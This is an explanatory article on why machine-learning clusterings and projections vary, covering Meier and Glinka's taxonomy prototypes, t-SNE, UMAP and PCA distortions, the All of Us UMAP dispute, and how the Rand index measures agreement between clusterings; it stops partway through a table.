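# How people make sense of varying machine-learning outputs, and how interfaces can show model uncertainty without overwhelming them

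## Why can one dataset give many different machine-learning results?

In machine learning, a computer program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many machine-learning methods sort items, for example by grouping survey answers by theme, placing articles on a map by similarity, or estimating which patients have a disease. The result is rarely the only one possible. A different model, setting or random starting number can move an item from one group to another even when the data stay the same. Output variability is the difference between results for the same data or request when the model, its settings or its random choices change.

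Most software shows one result. In *To Classify is to Interpret*, Meier and Glinka (2023) built two prototypes to show more than one. Both help people build a taxonomy, an ordered scheme of categories, for thousands of short texts.

The first prototype was for project managers at Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, which planned to ask citizens in 2022 what science should investigate. For test data, Meier and Glinka used questions from a similar campaign in Flanders, which had collected 10,559 of them in 2018. Sorting the questions by academic discipline would have disregarded the citizens' own perspective, so the categories had to come from the questions themselves. The second prototype was for experts in open government data. German authorities attach themes and keywords to the datasets they publish, but nobody enforces the official lists of themes. Meier and Glinka gathered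 154,605 descriptors that they could not link to any official list.

### From text to clusters

The variation starts before any model runs. Meier and Glinka shortened their list of descriptors to 16,207 by removing entries that held only numbers, dates or stop words (words such as "and"), taking out place names, merging near-identical spellings and dropping every descriptor that occurred three times or fewer. A cut-off of two would have left a longer list for every later step to work on.

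The next step was translation into English, because the Flemish questions were in Dutch, the government keywords were in German, and the default language model was more precise in English. Meier and Glinka accepted that this added uncertainty. For example, the German keyword "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench, and a keyword has no surrounding sentence to show which is meant.

A model then turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that items the model treats as similar lie close together. The default model was Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which gives 512 numbers per text. The version for open-data experts added further variants of that encoder, one of them multilingual, as well as an English and a German model from another family that each give 128 numbers per text. Chance plays almost no part in this step, because a trained model gives the same text the same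 numbers each time, but the choice of model matters a good deal. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising the breakfast buffet and the other the dinner and the wine. An embedding places them close together because both are about food, which is fine for some purposes but useless to a hotel manager who wants to know about breakfast.

In both prototypes, the user picks one text, and the program lists the texts with the nearest embeddings. The user adds some to a new category and others to an ignore list, and the search then widens. The program also plots the texts as points, and the user can outline a group of them.

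People can't view 512 dimensions directly, so the cloud requires a projection, which is a two-dimensional map of an embedding or other high-dimensional data. The ministry version used a method called t-SNE. The expert version offered t-SNE, PCA and MDS, with adjustable settings.

- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the flat plane along which the points spread out most. It has an exact solution, but it can miss structure that curves.
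- MDS (multidimensional scaling) places the points so that distances on the map come close to the original distances. Its metric form minimises the sum, over all pairs of points, of the squared difference between the two.
- t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points on the map step by step until the map's probabilities resemble the original ones.

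Different methods sometimes produce the same view of the data. *Manifold learning*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that the "classical" form of MDS is equivalent to PCA when the input consists of ordinary straight-line distances.

t-SNE can produce different maps of the same embedding. Its search for the best map can stop at any of several solutions that no small movement of the points would improve, and the points' starting positions determine which. Those positions usually depend on the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. The map also depends on the perplexity, a user setting that is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. A high value makes the map less sensitive to small structure. The scikit-learn guide recommends trying several seeds and keeping the map with the lowest error. This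 is sensible, but the reader still sees only one map and can't tell how much the rejected ones differed from it.

The last step, in the expert version only, was clustering, in which an algorithm divides the items into groups without labelled examples. Meier and Glinka used DBSCAN, which grows groups outward from dense spots, based on a radius and a minimum number of neighbours that the user sets. According to scikit-learn, DBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it marks isolated points as noise. It also has no random start. Points in the dense core of a group always end up together, and only points at the edge can change group, depending on the order in which the program processes them, according to teaching notes from HTW Dresden, a German university of applied sciences. Nearly all the variation at this step therefore comes from the two settings. They are hard to choose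 because one pair has to serve the whole dataset, and a radius that separates two tightly packed groups may cause the points in a looser group to be marked as noise.

Meier and Glinka ran all these steps in advance so that the interface would respond quickly, which produced 448 different model outputs. An expert could check where the keywords chosen so far for a category lay in several embeddings. If the keywords sat close together in one embedding but were scattered in another, the expert would have a reason to reconsider the category.

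The ministry's project managers got a simpler screen without this range of models. Meier and Glinka concede that this simplification works against their intention to confront users with a variety of outputs. They also judge the expert version's 448 outputs too many to compare visually on a continuous basis. The paper contains no user study, though they name one as their next step. The prototypes therefore show that such an interface can be built, but not how it affects users.

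The components have changed since 2023, but the overall method is much the same. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, used a newer OpenAI embedding model with 1,536 numbers per text, the projection method UMAP, and HDBSCAN, a clustering method derived from DBSCAN. Its researchers searched for good settings in two rounds. The values in the second round alone allow 360 combinations, and the researchers chose one. Every run used the random seed 42, so the search did not test how the results vary by chance. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, also builds taxonomies by clustering embeddings, but it adds the groups to a draft that no other user sees until a separate command publishes it.

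### Noise, limited knowledge, seeds and analysts

The choices in this pipeline are of different kinds, and more data or more computing would cure only some of them. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use a distinction that is standard in statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that generated the data, which no further data of the same kind will remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model and can shrink. For a model that predicts a value y from an input, the two add up:

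Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. The first term is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if we knew the parameters exactly. The second is how much the average prediction varies across plausible sets of parameters. How the uncertainty divides between the two terms depends partly on the model. For example, a die roll is random to someone who records only the number, but much less random to someone who can also track the hand, the table and the spin.

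The formula does not apply directly to a taxonomy, which has no future value to predict, but the distinction between noise in the data and limited knowledge still applies. A citizen's nine-character question may fit three categories equally well. This is noise in the data, and a better model cannot supply the information the citizen left out. Uncertainty about whether an English encoder suits German administrative keywords comes from limited knowledge, and a better model might help.

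Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty further. Some of it comes from training, where changing the random initialisation or the order of the data produces a different model. Some comes from having a finite sample. The rest is bias, which occurs when the family of models under consideration does not include the right one, and which persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. They add a separate category for a model applied to data unlike its training data, as general-purpose encoders usually are.

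Seeds are the easiest of these sources to demonstrate, because an analyst only has to change one number. Egger reports that standard text-clustering software often reaches an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Egger offers a competing tool and so has a stake in this figure. In the same paper, BERTopic, a popular program that combines UMAP and HDBSCAN, had an average score of 0.510 for agreement with known categories, with a standard deviation of only 0.026 between seeds. Changing the seed can apparently regroup many documents while barely changing the quality score.

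Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections of text with varying settings. In the larger collection, the program left between 41,846 and 62,180 sentences without a topic, depending on the run. The twentieth-largest topic held 117 sentences in one run and 1,421 in another. Results can also vary with k-means, an older algorithm that divides data into a number of groups fixed in advance. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, notes that k-means generally stops at a local optimum and may miss the best solution, so its results depend on where it starts. Compton contrasts BERTopic with k-means, regarding k-means as repeatable once the user has set the number of groups, but this is true only if the program also reuses the same starting points.

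An analyst's choices can affect a model's predictions far more than chance does. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, using models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 real patients and trained the models on synthetic data based on 1,022 others. They combined 33 variations in modelling method, 6 in how the data were defined and handled, and 3 in the hospital the data came from, which gave 594 scenarios. For each scenario they trained models on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models in total.

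| Average over the 100 test patients | One method, only the training sample varies | Method, data handling and hospital vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle 95% of risk estimates, 10,000 training patients | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Models that disagree with the majority on surgery, 400 training patients | 6% | 12% |
| Models that disagree with the majority on surgery, 10,000 training patients | 1% | 11% |

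For one patient, the models' risk estimates spanned 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. More data nearly eliminated the variation due to sampling but did very little to reduce the rest. The usual score for telling malignant from benign tumours, averaged over the models, stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so a reader who saw only accuracy figures would not have known that the models disagreed. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between patients in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. But Barreñada and colleagues also treat the researcher as a source of uncertainty that affects the others, through habits, skill and preferences for particular methods.

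An analyst also decides when to stop. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) examines this through a team at Xerox that was designing a course on laser printers. Sensemaking is the process of collecting information, organising it and revising an interpretation of it. The paper describes how people set up a representation, such as a form with fields for parts and faults, fill it with data, notice what does not fit, and change the form. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who co-wrote the paper, later described how intelligence analysts similarly gather information and reorganise it into structures that support reasoning.

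The Xerox team went through four versions of its form and then had a program cluster the descriptions of 21 printers. The program computed the distance between two items as a weighted sum of the differences between their properties, and people set the weights. If the pattern was unsatisfactory, for example because most items fell into one cluster, the designers would adjust the weights and run the program again. Automation reduced the effort of each round, so they could run many. They used a clustering they found satisfactory, so the output depended partly on their judgement.

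### Why agreement is not proof

A natural response to this variation is to run several models and trust what they agree on. A set of outputs for the same data, from repeated runs, different settings or different models, is called an ensemble, and agreement within it is informative. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. It clusters answers on 12 topics under 980 combinations of settings, for 11,760 fits in all. The number of clusters varied widely with the settings, but the median across topics never fell below 3.5, so the analysis consistently found several groups even though it didn't settle how many.

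Von Luxburg explains why people expect stable results to be right. If data has four well-separated groups, an algorithm set to find two may cut the data horizontally on one sample and vertically on the next. An algorithm set to find five has to split one of the real groups, and which one it splits will vary. The result stays the same across samples only when the algorithm is set to find four.

The argument fails when the data are not symmetric. Suppose there are three groups, two of them close together. A version of k-means that always finds the best solution, set to find two groups, will merge the close pair every time, so the result is stable but has the wrong number of groups. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) concludes more generally that stability cannot reveal that the number of clusters is too small, and proposes a second condition, that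 no cluster should itself contain a stable division.

Outputs can also agree because they share a mistake. If the translation program turns "Bank" into "bench", every English encoder that receives the translation will group a financial dataset with datasets about street furniture. The models in the expert version come from only two families, so some of their agreement may reflect their shared origins. Agreement between repeated runs of a single configuration is even weaker evidence, since those runs test only the effect of the seed. Egger's tool combines many clustering runs into one, and its quality score varies by only 0.007 between seeds, compared with 0.026 for BERTopic. But all of those runs start from the same embedding model, so repeating them would not reveal that model's errors.

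There may be no single correct way to group the Flemish questions. Von Luxburg and Mourer both point out that clustering has no ground truth to test against. One official might file a question about asthma in children under lungs and another under childhood, and either choice would be reasonable. Outputs therefore sometimes disagree because of an error and sometimes because the data support two useful readings, and users cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

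### One output or 448

An interface that shows only one output hides how much the results can vary. Meier and Glinka write that such an output "acts as a normative statement". The user sees how things are grouped but can't tell how much the grouping depends on the configuration. They wanted users to see the output as an interpretation they could accept or reject, which requires showing at least one alternative.

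Showing users all 448 outputs would not solve the problem. At ten seconds each, seeing them once would take about an hour and a quarter, and comparing every pair would take 100,128 comparisons. Researchers usually measure such effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People also weight the six scales by comparing them in 15 pairs. Many researchers skip the weighting, which can change the result. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) tried the full version on seven people in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, and the same ratings averaged 51.81 without weights and 65.29 with them.

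Meier and Glinka end by asking how to select the "best" models for users to choose from. Quality scores are not enough to decide this. Many outputs may score almost equally well (the set of all those within a chosen tolerance of the best is called the Rashomon set), and the top five could be near-copies of one another, which would look to the user like confirmation. The designer needs a handful of outputs that are all good enough to take seriously and different enough to show that the categories could have been drawn another way. The designer also needs to present them on a screen that a ministry official with 10,000 questions to sort will be willing to read.

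## How far can a two-dimensional map of complex data be trusted?

In Meier and Glinka's prototypes, a user can outline a group of points on a map and consider the texts inside as a possible category. This makes sense only if texts that are close on the map are also close in the embedding. Often they are, but no projection can preserve everything. Three points that are all one unit apart form a triangle on a sheet of paper. Adding a fourth point one unit from each of the others makes a pyramid, and no flat drawing can keep all of its distances equal. In general, n points at equal distances need n − 1 dimensions.

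Projection methods differ in which distances they distort. PCA and MDS keep large distances roughly right but may mix up close neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together and don't reliably preserve large distances.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes its procedure, which can be summarized in four steps.

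1. The program converts the distances d from each point i to every other point j into probabilities: p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²). Near points get high values and distant points get almost none. The width σᵢ controls how far point i's neighbourhood reaches.
2. The program chooses each σᵢ so that the effective number of neighbours equals the perplexity. Points in crowded areas get a small σ and points in sparse areas a large one. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives one value, pᵢⱼ, for each pair.
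3. The program places the points on the plane and computes matching values, qᵢⱼ, from their distances there. This time it uses 1 / (1 + distance²) instead of the exponential.
4. The program moves the points in small steps to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), the mismatch between the two sets of values, until no small movement helps.

Step 1 loses most of the information about distances between clusters. If σ is 1, a point one unit away has a weight of 0.61, a point five units away has a weight of 0.000004, and a point ten units away has a far smaller weight. The last two weights are practically zero, so the map hardly depends on whether another cluster is five or ten units away.

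Step 2 loses the relative sizes of clusters because σ adapts to the local density. A tight cluster and a loose one with the same number of points can therefore look about equally large.

Step 3 creates empty space on the map. If we ignore the sums that turn weights into probabilities, a weight of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of about 1.0 in the data and 0.8 on the map, and a weight of 0.01 to about 3.0 in the data and 9.9 on the map. Close pairs therefore end up slightly closer on the map, and moderately distant pairs end up much further apart. This prevents crowding in the middle of the map, but the white gaps can be far wider than anything in the data. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) introduces the Gap Index to measure this problem.

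UMAP, published in 2018, first builds a network by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and giving each link a strength. It then arranges the points on the plane so that a similar network results, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points may pack. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that distances between groups on a UMAP map are meaningless, as is the map's orientation.

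### The All of Us figure

One such map caused a public dispute in February 2024. All of Us, a US research programme that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers, published a UMAP projection of participants' genomes in *Nature*. The colours showed self-reported race and ethnicity, and the points formed distinct clusters that seemed to match those categories.

Kozlov (2024), in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, reported that Ewan Birney, deputy director-general of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, objected to the chart because he feared many people would take such figures as evidence that race and ethnicity closely follow genetics. Alexander Bick, who co-authored the paper containing the chart, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

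Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, examined whether UMAP could have produced the clusters in the All of Us data. Those data are hard for outsiders to obtain, so Irizarry used HapMap3, a similar public dataset. It included African Americans and Puerto Ricans, as well as British, Spanish and Yoruba people to represent European and West African ancestry. UMAP split the two American populations into two clusters, with some Puerto Ricans in the mainly African American cluster and some African Americans in the other.

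PCA gave a different picture of the same genomes. Its first axis separated the Europeans from the Yoruba, and the Americans were spread between them without a clear break, as expected for people with varying mixtures of ancestry. A reader can check which variants a PCA axis depends on, because each axis is a weighted sum of the genetic measurements, but can't do this for a UMAP axis.

This is good evidence that UMAP can make continuous data look like separate clusters, but it doesn't test the published figure, which used different data. A PCA study of the All of Us data themselves is more relevant. It found no isolated genetic groups corresponding to self-identified race, according to *Is Race a Social Construct or Genetic Biomarker?*, an article from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health.

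In *What it means to abandon race in science?*, Yudell and Hammonds (2024) object to using racial categories to represent genetic diversity. That objection would apply to a PCA map with the same labels, so a better projection would not have settled the whole dispute.

### Measuring how much two maps differ

Some differences between maps are harmless. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning, so a map that comes out turned on its side contains the same information. Procrustes distance allows for this. The program aligns two maps of the same items by shifting, rotating and scaling one of them, then measures what still differs:

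D = min Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (s·R·yᵢ + t)‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of item i on the two maps, s is the scaling, R the rotation and t the shift. Many versions also allow one map to be reflected. If the first map is centred and scaled so that its squared distances from the centre add up to 1, D runs from 0 (identical after alignment) to 1.

| Item | Original map | Quarter turn | Two items swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
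| Health | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Transport | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Housing | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Energy | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Procrustes distance from the original | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The quarter turn moves every item on the screen, but rotating the map back restores the original exactly. In the last column, only Housing and Energy have moved, but they have changed neighbours, and no rotation, shift or scaling can undo that.

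One drawback of Procrustes distance is that it treats all movement left after alignment the same. If ten clusters stay intact but change position relative to one another, the distance can be large even though a reader would find the same ten clusters. With t-SNE and UMAP, the arrangement of clusters is the least trustworthy part of the map.

### Maps that change and maps that repeat a mistake

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) measured how much UMAP's maps vary by running it repeatedly at its default settings on 31 datasets. They made 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 of each with 100,000 to two million, and 10 of each larger one. They then computed the Procrustes distance between the first map of each dataset and every later one. The average distance and its spread both differed greatly between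 datasets, so an analyst can't assume that UMAP will give steady maps of one dataset because it did so for another.

Nylund and colleagues show that a single map can mislead. On an artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could count different numbers of clusters. To address this, they produce a consensus map by aligning the maps from all the runs and giving each point its median position. This recovered the clusters in the circles data. They prefer the median to the mean because a point that alternates between two places would have a mean position between them, where no run put it.

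The other example is a Gaussian cloud, a single blob that is densest in the middle and thins out evenly. UMAP was extremely stable on this data, and the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single one. But the maps showed denser and sparser areas that the underlying distribution doesn't have, because UMAP reproduced accidental unevenness in the sample on every run. An analyst who checked the map by trying many seeds would become more confident in a false pattern. Von Luxburg makes a similar point about clustering, which can be stable and still wrong.

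Irizarry ran a similar experiment, but the maps did change. UMAP split 100 points from a single Gaussian distribution into separate groups, and did so differently each time. The two results are compatible because Irizarry's code draws 100 new points for each repetition, whereas Nylund and colleagues kept the points fixed and changed only the seed. Together, the experiments suggest that false structure can persist when only the seed changes, but not when the sample changes.

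Analysts rarely have a second sample, but they can simulate one. Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data before each run, or projected only part of the data each time, then aligned the maps and took the median. These small changes to the data alter which points count as neighbours, so a gap that exists only by chance in the sample tends to blur, while a gap much wider than the noise remains.

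They tried noise levels from 0.1% to 100% and samples of 1% to 99.9% of the points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure and had little effect on average quality scores. Higher noise levels made the map worse at keeping each point's immediate neighbours together, although several measures of clusters and overall layout improved. Subsampling also made the map worse at keeping immediate neighbours together. One measure of how well the map keeps groups apart was highest at 25% noise, and the error in overall distances was generally lowest when each run used 90% of the points.

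An analyst therefore has to decide what the map is for. Someone looking for broad themes in 10,000 citizens' questions could accept a lot of noise, but someone looking for near-duplicate questions could not. Adding noise to yes-or-no values changes their meaning, so subsampling is safer for that kind of data. Subsampling also takes less computing, although each point then appears in fewer maps.

The experiments covered only UMAP with its default settings. Nylund and colleagues also drew the ensembles in five ways, including small multiples and ellipses around each point, but they did not test whether any of these helps readers.

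### What the t-SNE theorems prove

Researchers had already proved that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues used mathematics to examine the reverse, asking how strong the clusters in the data are when the map shows clusters.

They measure strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

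The proof depends on a cancellation in step 1 of t-SNE. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum below it by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The probabilities don't change, so the widths and the possible maps don't change either. For example, if two points are at distances 1 and 2 from a third, their squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The second point was twice as far away as the first and is now only about 1.5% farther, but t-SNE treats the two situations as identical.

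Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original. t-SNE has the same set of possible final maps for both datasets at every perplexity, so a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to 0. They also prove that nearly identical datasets can produce completely different maps. In one demonstration, changing the squared distances between 200 equally distant points by at most 1% produced strikingly different maps.

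The theorem assumes that each cluster has at least two points, and it allows the dataset to use up to n − 1 dimensions for n points. Its "final maps" are all those at which the movement in step 4 would stop, and a particular run of t-SNE may reach any one of them. The theorem proves that impostors exist, but not that they are common. Bergam and colleagues built one from real measurements of 2,638 cells, with 50 numbers per cell, and its t-SNE map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Many analysts run PCA first to reduce the number of dimensions. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but in simulations, data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps.

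An impostor preserves the order of all distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbour. The map correctly shows which items are closest, but not how much closer they are.

The cancellation can also be useful, because random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect removes that amount. When Bergam and colleagues simulated two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map still correctly showed two groups. The map doesn't show where the constant comes from, so readers can't tell from it alone whether t-SNE is exaggerating weak clusters or recovering real ones from noise.

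t-SNE can also hide outliers. In step 1 each point's probabilities add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so even an extreme outlier has neighbours, and t-SNE pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues prove that the gap between an outlier and the rest of a t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. (If the rest is less than one unit wide, the width counts as one.) In practice, the gap was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart.

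None of these theorems covers UMAP. In preliminary experiments, UMAP also drew similar clusters for the real cells and the impostor, though in different positions.

### How researchers use the maps

The theory matters only if people draw conclusions from the maps that the maps can't support. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied this outside computer science in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*. They counted 21,249 papers that cite a projection method, most often t-SNE, PCA or UMAP. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. PCA was by far the most common method among these.

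Of the 71 papers, 65% used a map to compare several clusters, which was the most common use. Nearly half (48%) gave meaning to whole regions or axes, and only 7% discussed outliers. Authors commonly treated the distance between clusters as meaningful even when the method didn't preserve it. Some gave t-SNE or UMAP axes titles and grid lines, as if the directions meant something. Others ran statistical tests on the projected points, which the projection had distorted. Most papers did not report their settings.

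Cashman and colleagues also found that researchers most often used maps for confirmation. In one physics paper, the researchers measured honey with an electronic sensor, projected the results with PCA and took the separation between groups as evidence that the sensor could identify the flowers the honey came from. PCA is fairly safe here because it doesn't stretch gaps, but the same argument from a t-SNE map would be much weaker. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data instead, to test directly whether the groups can be told apart.

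Researchers who build visual analysis tools make similar mistakes. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues used earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which methods suit which questions.

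| What the analyst wants to know | Better suited, according to Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which items are close neighbours? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Which clusters are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Which items are outliers? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| How far apart are two items or clusters? | PCA, MDS |
| How clearly do known classes separate? | PCA, MDS |
| How dense is each cluster? | PCA, MDS |

Papers mostly used suitable methods for the first three questions but did so much less often for the others. The classification is coarse because it ignores settings such as perplexity, which can change what a map shows. The advice on outliers also conflicts with Bergam and colleagues' results. That advice relies partly on a user study in which people spotted outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. The study's finding may hold for points at the edge of a cluster, but given the fraud example, relying on t-SNE to find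 extreme cases would be unwise.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners. Eight had adjusted settings by hand until the map looked clear or attractive, and four of the 12 didn't know what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise anything less familiar. Hand-tuning is risky because many maps can score about equally well (a Rashomon set of embeddings), so an analyst can choose the one that fits a favourite hypothesis.

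There is little direct evidence on how readers interpret these maps, and De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that user studies have been relatively rare. In one exception, *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, 127 people recruited online saw a fixed map next to an animation that moved through many two-dimensional views of four-dimensional data, and judged whether both showed the same data. The main analysis covers 1,905 judgements in which the correct answer was always yes.

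As the three clusters in the data moved further apart, people recognised UMAP maps more often and t-SNE maps less often. In one example, t-SNE drew the clusters too close together and split one of them in two, so it can understate separation as well as exaggerate it. The result may not carry over to data analysts, who were not among the participants, or to real embeddings, which have far more dimensions than the four used here.

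### The case for keeping the maps

The strongest criticism came from biology, where researchers routinely map data from thousands of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that features that look strong in these maps, even the presence of clusters, can be arbitrary distortions. They compared making such a map to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

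Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this conclusion came from inadequate measures of quality. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances. But when they measured whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cells of the same type stay together, they found that the maps do contain biologically relevant information. This fits the theorem, in which the impostor has the wrong distances but the right neighbours. Irizarry also calls UMAP a useful tool for exploration, despite the title of the post. When applied to images of handwritten digits, UMAP tends to produce ten clusters, one for each digit, which are hard or impossible to separate in a two-dimensional linear projection.

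The two sides disagree less about the maps than about what analysts should do after looking at one. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises analysts never to take what they find with UMAP at face value and to confirm it by experiment. Cashman and colleagues describe a lung study that worked roughly this way. The researchers made a t-SNE map of lung cells and first checked that known cell types and diseased tissue separated on it. They then coloured the cells by two proteins, noticed high levels of both in one cell type in scarred lungs, and analysed those cells further. They got the idea from the map, but it didn't depend on the distance between any two clusters.

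Users of Meier and Glinka's prototypes can make a simpler check. After outlining a promising group on the map, they can pick a text from the middle and see whether the texts the program lists as most similar are also in the group. The program computes that list from the full 512-dimensional embedding, not from the map.

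## How can disagreement between clusterings be measured and shown?

Looking up a text's nearest neighbours in the embedding can confirm that a group's members are similar, but not that the group is the only sensible one, because the same texts can be similar in several ways.

Endert, Fox and colleagues (2012), in *The Semantics of Clustering*, gave 15 computer science students the same 50 documents about a fictional terrorist plot. Each student had an hour to uncover the plot and could arrange the documents freely across ten monitors. The software offered searching and highlighting but did not group the documents. Nine students grouped them mainly by topic, five laid them out by date, and one combined the two. The dataset included the correct solution to the plot but no correct grouping of the documents. Topic and date are both reasonable ways to arrange them, since topics show who is connected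 to whom and dates show the order of events.

The students made 86 groups. Only 26 had a word that occurred in every document, and in 13 of those the shared words included the name of a month. In 71 groups, the documents formed a chain. In one, the first document shared the word "arrested" with the second, and the second shared "cartel" with the third, but the first and third had no such word in common. Some group labels described the investigation instead of the texts, such as "junk" or "related but not big picture". An algorithm that uses only the words couldn't reproduce these groups, because they depend on what the student had already concluded.

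Wenskovitch and North (2020), in *An Examination of Grouping and Spatial Organization Tasks for High-Dimensional Data Exploration*, ran a related experiment with 17 index cards. Each card described an animal with five numbers for qualities such as size and fierceness. They chose the animals so that 15 of them could form three natural groups (predators, aquatic animals and large herbivores), with the bat and the squirrel left over. But the polar bear and the hippopotamus also swim, so other groupings made sense.

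Sixteen people with some data analysis experience sorted the cards. Eight saw the animals' names and eight saw only the numbers. Nine of the 16 made nested or overlapping groups. People who saw the names also used facts that weren't on the cards. One set the bat apart because it flies, and another considered how likely each animal was to be in a zoo.

Neither experiment measured how closely any two people's groupings agreed. This would have been difficult because the groups overlapped, and the usual measures require each item to be in exactly one group.

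People and algorithms can disagree even about whether a scatterplot contains more than one cluster. *Toward Perception-Based Evaluation of Clustering Techniques for Visual Analytics* compares 1,437 variants of clustering algorithms with the judgements of 34 people on 1,000 artificial scatterplots. The algorithms CLIQUE and DBSCAN reached at best slight agreement with the people. Meier and Glinka's expert prototype uses DBSCAN.

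### Counting pairs

The numbers that a program gives to clusters are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to check whether an item is in "group 1" both times. The Rand index, which the statistician William Rand proposed in 1971, avoids this problem by looking at pairs of items. It is the share of pairs that two clusterings treat the same way:

Rand index = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

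In this example, three clusterings divide six items, A to F, into ABC / DEF, AB / CDEF and ABCD / EF. The items form 15 pairs. ABC / DEF and AB / CDEF both put four pairs together (A–B, D–E, D–F and E–F) and keep six apart (A and B from each of D, E and F). They disagree on the other five pairs, which all involve C, the only item that changes cluster. They therefore agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.67.

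It's hard to tell whether 0.67 is good, because the Rand index can be high by chance. If two programs independently put 100 items into 20 random groups of five, the index averages about 0.92, because most pairs of items are in different groups in both clusterings.

The adjusted Rand index, which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published in 1985, corrects for this. It compares the actual overlap with the average overlap after randomly shuffling the items among groups of the same sizes:

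Adjusted Rand index = (a − pq/N) / ((p + q)/2 − pq/N)

Here a is the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, p and q are the numbers that each puts together, and N is the total number of pairs. For ABC / DEF and AB / CDEF, a is 4, p is 6, q is 7 and N is 15. Chance alone would produce 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 shared pairs, so the score is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

| Clusterings | Pairs together in both | Pairs apart in both | Rand index | Adjusted Rand index |
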